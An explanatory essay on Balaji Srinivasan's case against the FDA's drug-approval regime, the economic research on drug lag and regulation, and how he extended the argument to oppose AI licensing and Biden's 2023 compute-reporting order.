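# Balaji Srinivasan's critique of the FDA and his case against AI licensing

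## What does Srinivasan say is wrong with the FDA, and how did he come to be considered for a post there?

Balaji Srinivasan (born 1980) is an American-born entrepreneur and investor who has argued for more than a decade that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the agency that decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States, causes deaths by delaying new treatments. In January 2017 Donald Trump's transition team considered him for a post there. In 2023 he applied the same argument to artificial intelligence, warning that the first US rules for large AI models were the start of a "software FDA". By 2026 Americans were disputing whether AI should have its own version of the FDA, so the quality of his case against the agency now matters beyond drug regulation.

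Srinivasan came to the subject through genetics. He earned a doctorate in electrical engineering at Stanford, taught statistics and bioinformatics there, and published on microbial and population genetics. In 2007 he co-founded Counsyl, which tested prospective parents for genes that could cause inherited disease in their children. He became a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz in 2013 and the first chief technology officer of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase in 2018. His book *The Network State* (2022) proposes that online communities buy land around the world, link it, and eventually win diplomatic recognition as countries. He gave up his US citizenship in 2023 and now calls himself a citizen of Singapore.

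### What the FDA controls

The FDA's main power over drugs is premarket approval, which means a company may not sell a new drug until the agency has reviewed evidence about it and approved it. The agency did not start out with that power. *How The FDA Remade Drug Development*, by a former FDA employee, learninghealthadam, draws on the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's history of how the agency grew from a small office that policed misbranded drugs into the gatekeeper of a worldwide industry. A 1938 law required companies to submit evidence of safety, but they could sell a drug if the agency didn't object in time. Then thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, most of them outside the United States. Congress responded in 1962 with a law that required companies to prove a drug's effectiveness in well-controlled studies and wait for explicit approval before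 selling it.

In practice a company now runs three phases of human trials before it applies for approval. Phase 1 gives the drug to perhaps 20 to 100 people, mainly to learn about dose and safety. Phase 2 looks for signs of benefit in up to a few hundred patients, and phase 3 tests the drug in hundreds or thousands. Astral Codex Ten's *Beyond "Abolish The FDA"* points out that prescription requirements are a separate legal barrier, which can keep even an approved drug out of a patient's reach. Someone who wants to abolish the FDA still has to decide what to do about those requirements.

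The agency's power over genetic tests is much less certain. Many of them are laboratory-developed tests, which a single laboratory designs and runs in-house. The FDA long maintained that it could regulate these as medical devices, but mostly chose not to. In 2014 it proposed to start doing so, shelved the plan in late 2016, and issued a rule in May 2024. On March 31, 2025, a federal court in Texas struck the rule down, holding that the tests are laboratory services and that Congress gave the FDA no authority to regulate them as devices. The agency withdrew the rule that September.

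Counsyl sold a test of this kind. While Srinivasan was building the company, a policy change in Washington could have forced it to seek approval for the test. That gave him a commercial reason to dislike the agency, and also some direct experience of the problem.

### The candidacy of January 2017

Srinivasan came to Trump's attention through Peter Thiel, a venture capitalist advising the transition team. Thiel had invested in Srinivasan's bitcoin company, 21 Inc., according to HCPLive's *Trump Meets With Controversial Silicon Valley Figures on Potential FDA Jobs*. Thiel also had close ties to the other Silicon Valley candidate, Jim O'Neill, a managing director at Thiel's investment firm Mithril. Bloomberg had already named O'Neill as a possible head of the FDA, and Reuters had named Scott Gottlieb, a physician and former FDA deputy commissioner.

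On Thursday, January 12, 2017, Srinivasan and O'Neill met Trump in New York. The same day, Sean Spicer, the incoming White House press secretary, told reporters that both men "are being considered for positions in the FDA", according to Fierce Biotech's *Trump meets with tech leaders Srinivasan and O’Neill for FDA top job*, which cites CNBC. Spicer's statement is the firmest evidence available, but it mentions only "positions"; the claim that the job was commissioner, the top post, came from press reports. Mother Jones' *Brace Yourselves for the Libertarian Tech Bro Takeover of the FDA* (2017), citing the health news site STAT, reports that the two had met Trump to "discuss running the agency". Gizmodo's *Why Did Trump’s Top FDA Pick Delete All His Tweets?* reports that Bloomberg's unnamed sources said Srinivasan had "pulled ahead" of O'Neill. By January 16, Keown (2017) had written in *Silicon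 Valley Exec Meets Trump for FDA Job* that Srinivasan could be the front-runner.

Much of the coverage focused on qualifications. Mother Jones wrote that neither man was a doctor or a scientist, which is fair to O'Neill but a little unfair to Srinivasan, given his genetics papers. Srinivasan had no medical degree, however, and Gizmodo noted that commissioners for the previous 50 years had medical backgrounds.

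He then deleted all but one of his tweets, of which the Internet Archive had last logged about 11,000. Gizmodo guessed that the reason might be his attacks on the FDA, possible conflicts of interest, or some unflattering remarks about Trump, but could not confirm any of these. The archived tweets are hostile to the agency. In one he wrote, "For every thalidomide, many dead from slowed approvals." In another, which Fierce Biotech reprinted, he said that anyone who wanted a new drug, or wanted to go beyond human biology altogether, should care about the FDA because "they are the man to beat—or escape, via exit".

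The candidacy faded without any announcement. Endpoints News' *Libertarian ideas on FDA deregulation threaten biotech* reported, again without naming a source, that he might no longer be in line for the job. Trump chose Gottlieb in March, and the Senate confirmed him in May. Around the start of 2018, the journalist Nick Gillespie said in an interview, Reason's *Balaji Srinivasan*, that Srinivasan had talked with Trump about heading the FDA. Srinivasan did not dispute this or describe the meeting. He praised Gottlieb for letting companies sell genetic tests directly to consumers and for making it easier to bring out medical apps.

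### The argument

A drug regulator can make two kinds of error. A false approval (a Type I error) lets through a drug that harms people or does nothing for them, and a false rejection (a Type II error) blocks or delays a good one. Long before Srinivasan, critics of the FDA were saying that officials face consequences for false approvals but hardly ever for false rejections. If an approved drug injures people, they can sue, and Congress can hold hearings. Most people who die because a drug was delayed never learn that it was in development. An official who wants to keep the job will therefore ask for another trial, even when the delay kills more people than the trial protects.

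In his thalidomide tweet, Srinivasan compares the size of the harms, accepting that false approvals do terrible harm but asserting that slow approvals do more. (Thalidomide is an awkward example for him, since an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept it off the American market by asking for more evidence.) He comes closer to the point about incentives in The Network State Podcast's *The Don't Die Network State with Bryan Johnson* (2026), a conversation with an entrepreneur known for trying to slow his own aging. There he likens the FDA to the agency that runs airport security, suggests that such bodies "just care about optics", and complains that they do not weigh the two kinds of error against each other. RDCO's *Abuses of the American Regulatory System With Balaji Srinivasan*, a summary of a 2022 interview, gives the full argument that officials get into trouble for approving a bad drug and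 look safe when they hold back a good one. A summary is weaker evidence than a transcript, but the view fits what he says elsewhere.

The remark about optics is the weaker version of the argument because it relies on a guess about what officials care about. The incentive would push them toward delay even if they all cared only about patients.

He puts more weight on drug lag, the time patients wait for a useful drug because of testing and review requirements, and credits the economist Alex Tabarrok here. Suppose the FDA approves a drug six years after the company applied. The drug hasn't changed in that time, so the additional illness and death over those years, he told Johnson, is "directly attributable to FDA". He calls these losses "the unseen" and has thought of running Google ads to find people whose parent or sibling died of a condition a few years before a drug for it arrived.

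The arithmetic is simple: if a drug saves 10,000 lives a year, a six-year delay costs 60,000. The trouble is that this starts from a drug that everyone now knows to be good, and nobody knew that at the time. Let *p* be the chance that a drug awaiting a decision is good, *B* the lives it would save each year if it is, and *H* the lives it would cost each year if it is not. Releasing it at once, instead of waiting *t* years to find out, saves on average

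*t* × [*pB* − (1 − *p*)*H*]

lives. Srinivasan's calculation sets *p* at 1. Take *B* as 10,000 and *H* as 2,000, figures chosen only for illustration. If half of such drugs are good, each year of waiting costs 4,000 lives on average, and Srinivasan is right. If one in ten is good, each year of waiting saves 800.

So drug lag does real harm, but how much it counts against the FDA depends on numbers that Srinivasan doesn't give. His six-year figure is also misleading about the present. The agency now aims to review a standard new drug within about a year of submission. Most of the wait comes earlier, during the trials, which are needed to find out what *p* is. Srinivasan partly concedes this when he says that the agency gains "pure information" during the delay, but he counts that against the delay when it is the main argument for it.

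Another familiar complaint is that the cost of compliance protects large firms. Trials cost roughly the same whoever runs them, so a company with many products and plenty of cash can afford them when a startup can't. Over time the big firms may come to like the rules, and the regulator may come to serve the firms it oversees, which economists call regulatory capture. Libertarian critics of the FDA commonly allege capture, but Srinivasan mostly leaves it implicit. He tweeted that "big bad pharma" was "only half the story" because "FDA sets the incentives", and his praise of Gottlieb was partly about lower barriers to entry, but he didn't claim in either case that drug companies had captured the FDA. Not everyone in the industry blamed the regulator. In the week of the Trump meeting, Stanley Crooke, the head of the drug company Ionis, told Fierce Biotech that the industry suffered from low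 productivity and might not be innovative enough.

His fullest argument is about personal liberty. He told Reason that the law lets people skydive, bungee jump and go to war, and in some places lets them end their own lives, so it should also let them "take an informed risk for a treatment that can help you". He sums this up as "your body, your choice". He says that test pilots died in the early days of aviation, and that without them there would have been no air travel. He also raised the case of people who are already dying when he spoke to Johnson, and cited ACT UP, the AIDS activists who pressed the FDA around 1990 to release experimental drugs. They argued that patients with no other hope had little to lose.

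This argument does not depend on whether the FDA saves lives overall. Even if it does, someone could still object that it has no business overruling a competent adult. But the argument does depend on the adult's choice being "informed". The first people to take an untested drug can't look up its risks the way a skydiver can look up how many skydivers die, because the figures do not exist until somebody runs the study, and a company that may sell without one has less reason to pay for it. The argument also covers only risks that stay with the person who takes them. Srinivasan acknowledged this limit in Conversations with Tyler's *Balaji Srinivasan on the Power and Promise of the Blockchain* (2018), where he called vaccines "a real edge case" for people who generally believe in live and let live, since someone who refuses one can infect others. He suggested only that refusers might quarantine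 themselves, which he did not expect them to do.

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to an institution in decline: complain and try to change it (voice), or leave (exit). Srinivasan favors exit as the remedy, and adds that those who leave should build a rival. He says all progress happens this way, as each new organization becomes rigid with age and the next generation leaves it. He likes to compare governments with companies, and the opening segment of The Network State Podcast's *Cory Levy and Balaji on Where Talent Should Go* (2025) is headed "It was easier to start Netflix than reform Blockbuster".

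A rival to the FDA would need some government's permission to let people take its drugs, whereas Netflix did not need Blockbuster's permission to rent out films. It is also somewhat odd that Srinivasan, who believes in exit, went to Trump Tower to discuss a job in the institution he wants to leave.

### What he would put in its place

His answer when Gillespie asked what he would have done as commissioner partly explains the oddity. He proposed keeping "most, or really all, of the existing FDA intact" and opening "special innovation zones" alongside it. This is much more modest than his tweets, or than Gizmodo's description of him as wanting to burn the agency to the ground. His models were the areas where the aviation authority allows drones to fly under lighter rules, and the "sandboxes" in which some financial regulators let startups try things out. An institution such as the Mayo Clinic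 might oversee a medical zone, where any willing doctor could treat any willing patient. The zones would offer a form of exit that doesn't require leaving the country. They would also produce evidence, since one could compare patients inside them with patients outside.

More ambitiously, Srinivasan proposes replacing the FDA's judgment with patients' pooled experience of drugs. According to Fierce Biotech, he already believed in 2017 that digital technology could regulate better than the FDA. He explained the idea to Johnson by comparing it to Uber, where a rating earned in New York follows a person to London. He argues that human biology is much the same everywhere, so a similar system could collect people's responses to drugs from every country in real time and match them to patients with similar genes. The FDA does monitor drugs after approval, but he complains that its monitoring has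 nowhere near this reach.

Ratings would work best for drugs whose effects anyone can see, and he thinks those are the drugs that matter. His model is insulin. Frederick Banting and Charles Best began their experiments in Toronto in 1921, and by 1923 the drug company Eli Lilly was producing insulin at scale for North America. Controlled studies, he says, are for "teasing apart small effect sizes". His modern example is the weight-loss drug Ozempic, which he compares to caffeine because people who take it know that it works.

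Ozempic is a better example for the other side. Weight loss is easy to see, but doctors also prescribe its active ingredient, semaglutide, to prevent heart attacks and strokes. In the SELECT trial, published in 2023, more than 17,000 people with heart disease received semaglutide or a placebo. Over roughly three years, 6.5 percent of those on the drug had a heart attack or stroke or died of cardiovascular causes, compared with 8 percent of those on the placebo. A patient who has no heart attack can't tell whether the drug prevented one, and a million patient reviews couldn't show it either without a comparison group. The same is true of rare harms, such as the cases of blindness blamed on drugs of this class in lawsuits that Johnson himself brought up.

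Srinivasan would go abroad for what the United States does not allow. On the podcast, he offered a $1 million prize to anyone who takes a treatment with a visible effect in animals or people, gets it working and legal in a willing country, and makes the data public. Patients would waive their legal claims, accepting the risk as test pilots do with a new aircraft. *The Network State* outlines a larger version of this idea, in which a community negotiates a full exemption from the FDA's jurisdiction.

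O'Neill, who in 2025 became deputy secretary of the department that oversees the FDA, had proposed a different change in a 2014 speech. He wanted to undo the core of the 1962 law for everyone. The FDA would still check that drugs were safe, but companies could sell them before proving that they worked. Scientific American's *Trump Considers FDA Chief Who Says People Should Use Medicines* quotes him as saying, "Let people start using them, at their own risk," with proof of efficacy to follow. Srinivasan's 2018 plan would instead have kept the national rule and let people opt out of it.

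By 2026 Srinivasan's and O'Neill's positions were closer. Srinivasan told Johnson that testing for safety is cheap, that testing for efficacy is what costs the money, and that one could have "a totally different drug regime that just tested for safety". He raised this as a possibility and did not work it out. His idea and O'Neill's share a problem, because cheap safety trials are small and can miss rare harms. If a drug kills one user in 1,000, a trial of 100 people has about a 10 percent chance of seeing at least one such death. A trial of 3,000 has about a 95 percent chance, but trials of that size are usually the expensive ones that companies run to prove efficacy. A regulator also cannot always judge safety without considering efficacy. Chemotherapy drugs are poisonous, and doctors accept that because trials have shown that they prolong life.

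## Does research on drug regulation support him?

Suppose a good drug would save 5,000 lives a year, and a regulator holds it back for two years of testing, so 10,000 people die who might have lived. The same testing would catch a bad drug that kills 1,000 people a year. Suppose also that without testing, doctors would take three years to notice the deaths and stop prescribing the bad drug, which by then would have killed 3,000 people. If companies bring forward one bad drug for every good one, testing causes 7,000 more deaths than it prevents, and Srinivasan is right.

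As with Srinivasan's six-year example, a low enough share of good drugs reverses the answer. Other assumptions can reverse it too. If doctors need twelve years to notice the harm, which is plausible when a drug causes heart attacks in people who were already likely to have one, one bad drug kills 12,000 people. If an older drug already saves 4,000 of the 5,000, the new one saves only 1,000 more a year, so the delay leads to 2,000 deaths while the testing prevents 3,000.

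The example leaves out the drugs that nobody develops because testing costs too much. Economists started there.

### New drugs before and after 1962

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman published the first major cost-benefit study of the 1962 efficacy law. Companies had introduced about 42 new chemical entities a year (drugs based on a molecule not sold before) from 1951 to 1962, and about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate what would have happened without the law, Peltzman used a model in which demand for medicine drove the supply of new drugs. He fitted it to data from 1948 to 1962 and projected it forward. He attributed the whole gap between the projected and actual numbers of new drugs to the law.

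Losing those drugs would not matter if they were useless, so Peltzman looked at sales. If exaggerated claims had misled doctors, demand for a new drug should have fallen as they learned how well it worked, but demand had hardly changed four years after launch. According to Seidman in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, Peltzman estimated that having fewer ineffective drugs saved about $100 million a year. He estimated the losses at $300 million to $400 million a year from fewer drugs and less information, plus another $50 million from weaker competition.

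The sales test works only if doctors find out when a drug does nothing. Seidman, a political scientist writing in 1977, doubted that they learn much from experience without large controlled experiments. The FDA's review of drugs first sold between 1938 and 1962 gives some support to his view. By 1984 the agency had classed roughly 1,050 of about 3,400 products as ineffective, and doctors had prescribed many of them for years.

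Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978), objected instead that Peltzman's model left out everything else that might have reduced the supply of new drugs. Companies might have used up the easy discoveries, and safety testing was becoming more expensive anyway. Thalidomide had also frightened doctors and manufacturers. The economist Stanley Lebergott told the Senate that fewer venturesome drugs would have appeared even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing".

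Grabowski and colleagues used Britain as a control, since British companies faced the same problems but did not have to prove efficacy until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. They estimated that regulation had multiplied the cost of each new American drug by between 1.8 and 2.3, using assumptions that should understate its effect. The comparison is fairly rough because they had only two years of British data from before the American law. Still, it suggests that Peltzman was right that the law reduced drug innovation, but wrong to attribute the whole decline to it.

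William Wardell, a pharmacologist, compared the drugs available in Britain and the United States from 1962 to 1971 and concluded that American caution had harmed patients more than it helped them. FDA officials told the Senate in 1973 that Americans lacked no significant drug, but the head of the agency's drug bureau retracted that claim in 1974, when he testified alongside Wardell. FDA staff also told Seidman that one official, who distrusted anything a drug company told him, had been able to block heart drugs. The agency approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972.

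That is one of the strongest examples for Srinivasan's case. But one of the British heart drugs that critics cited at the time was practolol, which turned out to damage patients' eyes and scar the lining of the abdomen. Its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s.

### What happened when reviews got faster

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and in return the agency accepted deadlines. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, estimated that patients gained the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life from getting drugs sooner. They estimated that unsafe drugs took away no more than about 56,000 years, even assuming that the fee system caused every later safety withdrawal and that the withdrawn drugs had helped nobody.

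This is good evidence for faster review, with some reservations. The benefits come from sales figures converted into years of life, so the estimate relies, like Peltzman's, on buyers knowing what a drug is worth. The estimated loss includes only harm from drugs that companies withdrew, not from those that stayed on sale. The 1992 law made officials read applications faster but still required proof that a drug works, so the evidence supports hiring reviewers much more than it supports dropping trials.

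With Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn, the FDA historian Daniel Carpenter found that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely than others to have severe safety problems later. The FDA pointed out mistakes in their 2008 paper, and Carpenter corrected the figures. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, 15 percent of 88 drugs approved near the deadline later had a severe safety problem, compared with 5 percent of the 226 other drugs. A severe problem meant a withdrawal or a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a drug's label.

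The gap amounts to about nine additional drugs with serious problems over twelve years. Rushed decisions could explain it, but so could difficult applications, which would take longer to review and lead to more problems. Carpenter himself said nobody could point to a case where "an extra two months would have made the difference", according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. A drug with a severe warning may still save more people than it harms.

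By the 2000s the FDA was no longer slow by international standards. Nicholas Downing and colleagues, writing in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2012, found a median review time of 322 days at the FDA and 366 at the European Medicines Agency for drugs approved from 2001 to 2010. For 2011 to 2015, they later found medians of 306 days at the FDA and 383 at the European agency. The transatlantic lag that Wardell described had disappeared, at least in the review itself, though both agencies could still be too slow.

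### How much proof for which disease?

The FDA usually wants a trial result so good that a useless drug would have no more than a 2.5 percent chance of producing it by luck. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated which threshold would do patients the least overall harm for each disease. They got 23.9 to 27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer, about ten times looser than the FDA's threshold, and 1.2 to 1.5 percent for prostate cancer, which is stricter.

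Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) set out the method in an earlier version. They scored the severity of each disease from 0 to 1, using deaths and disability among the people who have it. Pancreatic cancer scored 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05. The side effects of medical treatment scored 0.07. A false approval exposes patients to side effects without helping them, while a false rejection leaves them with the disease. A false rejection is therefore about ten times as bad as a false approval for pancreatic cancer, and slightly less bad for prostate cancer.

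For a trial of a given size, their model comes down to a simple rule. Let *p* be the chance, before the trial, that the drug works, *c*₁ the harm per patient of a false approval, and *c*₂ the harm per patient of a false rejection. The regulator should approve the drug if the trial's results are at least

[(1 − *p*) / *p*] × (*c*₁ / *c*₂)

times as likely from a drug that works as from one that does not. Montazerhodjat and Lo set *p* at one half, so the first factor is 1. For prostate cancer the hurdle is 0.07 / 0.05, or 1.4. For pancreatic cancer it is about 0.1, which means approving a drug even when the results are several times likelier to have come from a useless one.

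That is a startling instruction, and it depends on generous assumptions. The model counts a false rejection as costing the patient the full severity of the disease, as though an effective drug would cure it. Erlotinib, which the FDA approved for pancreatic cancer in 2005, added about ten days to median survival. Suppose an effective drug removes a tenth of the burden. With the trial kept at the same size, the best threshold then drops from about 28 percent to about 8. If only one in ten of the drugs tested works, it drops further, to about 1.4 percent, and the FDA's standard starts to look lax. (One in ten is too gloomy for drugs that have already done well in phase 2, but the result is clearly sensitive to *p*.)

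The exact figures therefore deserve little weight. The ranking is much more reliable, because a deadlier disease with no good treatment makes wrongly rejecting a drug worse without changing the drug's side effects. In the 2015 version, the best threshold was looser than 2.5 percent for 20 of 25 diseases, but these came from a list of leading causes of early death, where one would expect caution to do the most harm.

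FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) used Montazerhodjat and Lo's working paper to argue that the FDA is far too conservative and that its victims lie in an "invisible graveyard". The two researchers were more careful, and called it "uninformed and vacuous" to accuse a regulator of too much or too little caution without specifying the burden of disease.

The FDA is already more flexible about evidence for serious illnesses. Since 1992 it has approved some drugs on early signs of benefit, such as a shrinking tumor, and asked for confirmation later. In January 2026 it issued draft guidance on Bayesian methods, which let researchers combine a trial's results with what they knew beforehand. *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026) supports the agency's decision to treat this prior knowledge as "pre-study information" instead of subjective belief.

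### Thalidomide

An FDA lawyer once told Seidman that thalidomide would be on the market if it cured leukemia. In 2006 the agency approved it for multiple myeloma, another blood cancer, with strict precautions against pregnancy.

In *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*, Javorsky describes how Frances Kelsey, a month into her job at the FDA, received the application to sell thalidomide as a sedative in 1960 and withheld approval through dozens of visits from the company. Abroad, the drug injured at least 10,000 children. About 20,000 American patients still took it, because the law let companies hand out unapproved drugs for loosely supervised "investigational" use. Ten babies were born with deformities after their mothers took thalidomide from domestic sources early in pregnancy.

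Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide shows the value of waiting, since the birth defects came to light in Europe while she was still asking for data. But she was enforcing the 1938 law, which concerned safety. Thalidomide is a good argument for premarket safety review and for controls on experimental use. It is a much weaker argument for the efficacy requirement, which is the part Jim O'Neill wanted to remove.

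### Why drug companies might want a strict FDA

When Srinivasan's and O'Neill's names came up in 2017, the trade publication Endpoints News warned that deregulation "born out of a disgust for the bureaucracy" could be a mistake. Drug companies have a reason to defend their regulator. A company whose drug works needs doctors to prescribe it and insurers to pay for it, and approval helps them distinguish it from a drug that does nothing but is sold with the same claims. In April 2023, after a federal judge in Texas suspended the approval of the abortion drug mifepristone, hundreds of pharmaceutical and biotech executives signed an open letter defending the FDA's authority.

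AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) cites a related argument by the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out.

Established companies also benefit when rivals can't afford trials, so their support for requiring trials proves little by itself. Perhaps private certifiers or insurers could demand the same evidence the FDA does. Off-label prescribing, in which doctors use an approved drug for a purpose the FDA has not reviewed, gives some idea of whether they would. In 2006 David Radley and colleagues estimated that about a fifth of prescriptions for common drugs were off-label, and that nearly three-quarters of those had little or no scientific support. Patients or their insurers still paid for them.

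### The missing coronavirus tests

The shortage of COVID-19 tests in early 2020 is probably the best recent case for Srinivasan's side, though the FDA shares the blame with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The CDC designed the first American test, and the FDA authorized it on February 4. Within days, state laboratories found the kits unreliable. The CDC had contaminated one component and designed another badly, and it took most of the month to find a workaround. The CDC also limited testing mainly to people who had been to China or had met someone known to be infected.

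The CDC made those mistakes, but the FDA made its own by leaving the country without an alternative to the CDC's kits. Hospital and university laboratories normally run their own tests without asking the FDA, as Counsyl did. Once the government declared an emergency, however, the FDA required special authorization for coronavirus tests, so the emergency made the rules stricter. Until February 29, qualified laboratories had to wait for the FDA to review their applications before they could start testing patients. The faulty kits and the FDA's rule would each have mattered less without the other.

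South Korea also required authorization, but it cleared its first commercial test on February 4 and others soon after, so approval need not take a month. When the FDA let companies sell antibody tests without authorization in March, so many inaccurate ones appeared that it tightened the rules in May.

The agency did better with Covid-19 vaccines, where patients got most of the benefit of speed and still had the evidence of a trial. In December 2020 it authorized the first one three weeks after the application, based on a trial of more than 40,000 people. *Peltzman Revisited*, which updates the 1973 analysis, describes the net benefits of accelerated vaccine approval as "unprecedented".

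### Speed and independence in 2025 and 2026

People who wanted a faster FDA got some of what they asked for under the second Trump administration. In June 2025 the agency announced vouchers meant to cut the review time for selected drugs from ten to twelve months to one or two. In February 2026 its leaders said that approval would by default require one main trial instead of the traditional two.

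The agency was losing experienced people over the same period. In March 2025, the health department announced about 3,500 job cuts at the FDA and forced out Peter Marks, who ran the FDA's vaccine center. Richard Pazdur, a veteran cancer regulator, took over the drug center that November and decided to retire about three weeks later. The FDA still approved 46 novel drugs in 2025, close to the 50 it approved in 2024.

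The FDA's independence is the bigger worry. In November 2025, obesity drugs from Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk received vouchers as the companies agreed to price cuts with the White House. In February 2026, the FDA refused to review Moderna's application for a new flu vaccine but changed its mind about a week later. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, alleges that the agency could impose additional drug reviews for "clearly political motives".

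A regulator can be quick on average and still treat companies according to their standing with the government, a problem that Srinivasan's complaint about false approvals and false rejections doesn't really cover. If a regulator does this, doctors learn less from its approvals about whether a drug works, and the industry loses what it valued in a strict FDA.

### Too cautious, or better abolished?

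The evidence supports the narrower criticism that the FDA has at times been much too cautious, as with heart drugs around 1970 and coronavirus tests in February 2020, and that a single standard of proof suits some diseases badly. It does not show that patients would be better off if drugs did not need approval.

*Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), reposted from FDAReview.org, comes close to making that claim, arguing that the FDA "kills and harms, on net". It compares the United States before and after 1962, the United States with other countries, and approved uses of drugs with off-label uses. None of these comparisons includes a market without premarket review. American companies already had to submit safety evidence before 1962, and Britain began reviewing the safety of new drugs in 1963. A drug prescribed off-label has already passed trials for another use, so doctors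 know a good deal about its dose and side effects.

Until 1938, companies could sell new drugs to Americans without any such review. In 1937, one company sold an antibiotic called Elixir Sulfanilamide without testing whether it was poisonous. It killed more than 100 people, many of them children.

Wardell, who did as much as anyone to document the drug lag, wanted to keep the regulator but release new drugs earlier to doctors and hospitals equipped to monitor the patients. Srinivasan suggested something close to this for the Mayo Clinic some forty years later.

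## How did he turn the argument on AI?

By 2023, anyone could check Srinivasan's complaints about the FDA against decades of its decisions. When he began warning of an FDA for software, no such agency existed, so he was objecting to what he thought a much smaller rule would become.

He made the case on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, in a two-hour episode titled *Balaji Srinivasan on Polytheistic AI, Human-AI Symbiosis, and Prospects for AI Control*. He recorded it with the host, Nathan Labenz, on December 11, 2023. Labenz describes himself as a "techno optimist libertarian" on almost every issue, so the two disagreed much more about AI than about government.

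### What Biden's order required

Six weeks earlier, President Biden had signed an executive order on AI. It required any company training a model with more than 10^26 arithmetical steps in total to report to the government its training plans, its precautions against theft of the model, and the results of its safety tests. Longterm Wiki's *US Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* lists a lower threshold, 10^23, for biological models.

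A company would have had to run about 30,000 of the best chips of the time for roughly three months to reach 10^26 operations. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model in 2023, took about a fifth of that much computation, so the rule probably covered no model then on sale.

Srinivasan called this a "compute ban" and likened it to the remark, wrongly credited to Bill Gates, that 640K of memory should be enough for anybody. But the order didn't ban or cap computation. A company that crossed the threshold could send in its report and release the model even if officials disapproved. Even the 1938 drug law gave officials more power, since they could object before a drug went on sale.

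Srinivasan knew that the threshold was high, but it didn't reassure him. He called the order "just the beginning" of an attempt to build a "software FDA" that would slow and control the whole industry. A few months later, *Chilson Testimony* (Chilson, 2024) made the milder complaint to Congress that the order would probably add to the regulatory burden on software in general.

### How a small rule grows

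Srinivasan's main example of a small rule that grew is the income tax, from which he concludes that "Slippery slope isn't a fallacy. It's literally how things work." The first tax form was simple, he said, and only the very rich had to fill it in. He is broadly right. In 1913 the tax took 1 percent of incomes above $3,000, which few Americans earned, and by the end of the Second World War most workers paid it.

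Many small rules stay small, however, so Srinivasan's argument depends on why this one would have grown. He says that social media had disrupted Washington and officials wanted to stop the next disruption. A better explanation is that the order set its threshold at a fixed number, while the computation that went into the largest models was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, companies at a fifth of the threshold would pass it in little more than a year, even if officials did nothing. The order also required the Commerce Department to keep the technical definition up to date, so officials could have lowered the number without asking Congress.

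The FDA's history also partly supports him. A small office did end up with a veto over every new drug, but Congress expanded its powers in response to drug disasters. If AI regulation grows the same way, a disaster will probably have more to do with it than a reporting form. The AI reporting rule did not grow. Trump revoked the order after fifteen months, on the first day of his second term, as Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recounts.

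Srinivasan also thinks that fear leads to bad rules. Fear of terrorism led to the airport security agency, he says, and fear of "terminators" would lead to a million rules about who can set up a server. He develops the example of nuclear power further, blaming the rules of the early 1970s for leaving the United States with nuclear weapons but little nuclear electricity.

The rule he means requires nuclear operators to keep radiation as low as reasonably achievable. Suppose a reactor could produce a unit of electricity for 3 cents when coal costs 5. A regulator might say that another 2 cents' worth of safety is reasonable because the operator can afford it, which would make nuclear power as expensive as coal. If engineers then find a way to save a cent, the regulator can require another cent's worth of safety, and the electricity gets no cheaper.

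That would be a serious flaw in any regulator, but it may not explain what happened to nuclear power. The rule requires officials to weigh the cost of an improvement against its benefit to public health, which ought to stop the spending much sooner, so the complaint is about how they applied it. High interest rates and badly run construction projects also raised costs. France regulates its reactors too, and gets about two-thirds of its electricity from them. Still, an AI agency could make the same mistake if it made companies spend every saving from cheaper computing on more tests. Nothing in Biden's order worked like that, though a licensing system might.

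### Who would want the rules

Srinivasan expects much of the push for AI licensing to come from licensed professions. Nobody needs a license to write software, he pointed out, so programmers took up AI as soon as it was useful. Doctors and lawyers have licenses and powerful lobbies, and AI threatens to do much of their work for almost nothing. He predicted that they would use worries about AI safety to protect their incomes, and that people who sincerely fear AI would help them without meaning to.

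Some of this has happened. In August 2025 Illinois barred companies from offering AI therapy without a licensed professional, and the state's association of social workers supported the law. But chatbots had given some distressed people terrible advice, so the association had a good reason to support the law regardless of how it affected its members' incomes.

Srinivasan thought San Francisco's AI companies had lobbied for rules that would end up stifling them. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, made the more usual allegation of regulatory capture in Hardcore Software's *211. Regulating AI by Executive Order is the Real AI Risk*.

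Srinivasan's case against the FDA centers on the people who die waiting for a good drug. This is the best part of his case, but oddly, he never mentioned an equivalent for AI. Labenz came closer, saying that his standard reason for wanting AI is good medical advice for everyone at pennies per visit. If AI can provide that, a rule that delays it for a year causes deaths in the same way that drug lag does. Srinivasan agreed about the medical advice but didn't draw that conclusion.

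He relied more on the government's motives. He said officials "don't care about AI safety" and want "AI control". He inferred this from Washington's record, above all on COVID-19. He said the US government had funded the virus in Wuhan, qualifying the claim as "credibly alleged". He also cited Washington's part in the war in Ukraine, which he thinks risked a nuclear war.

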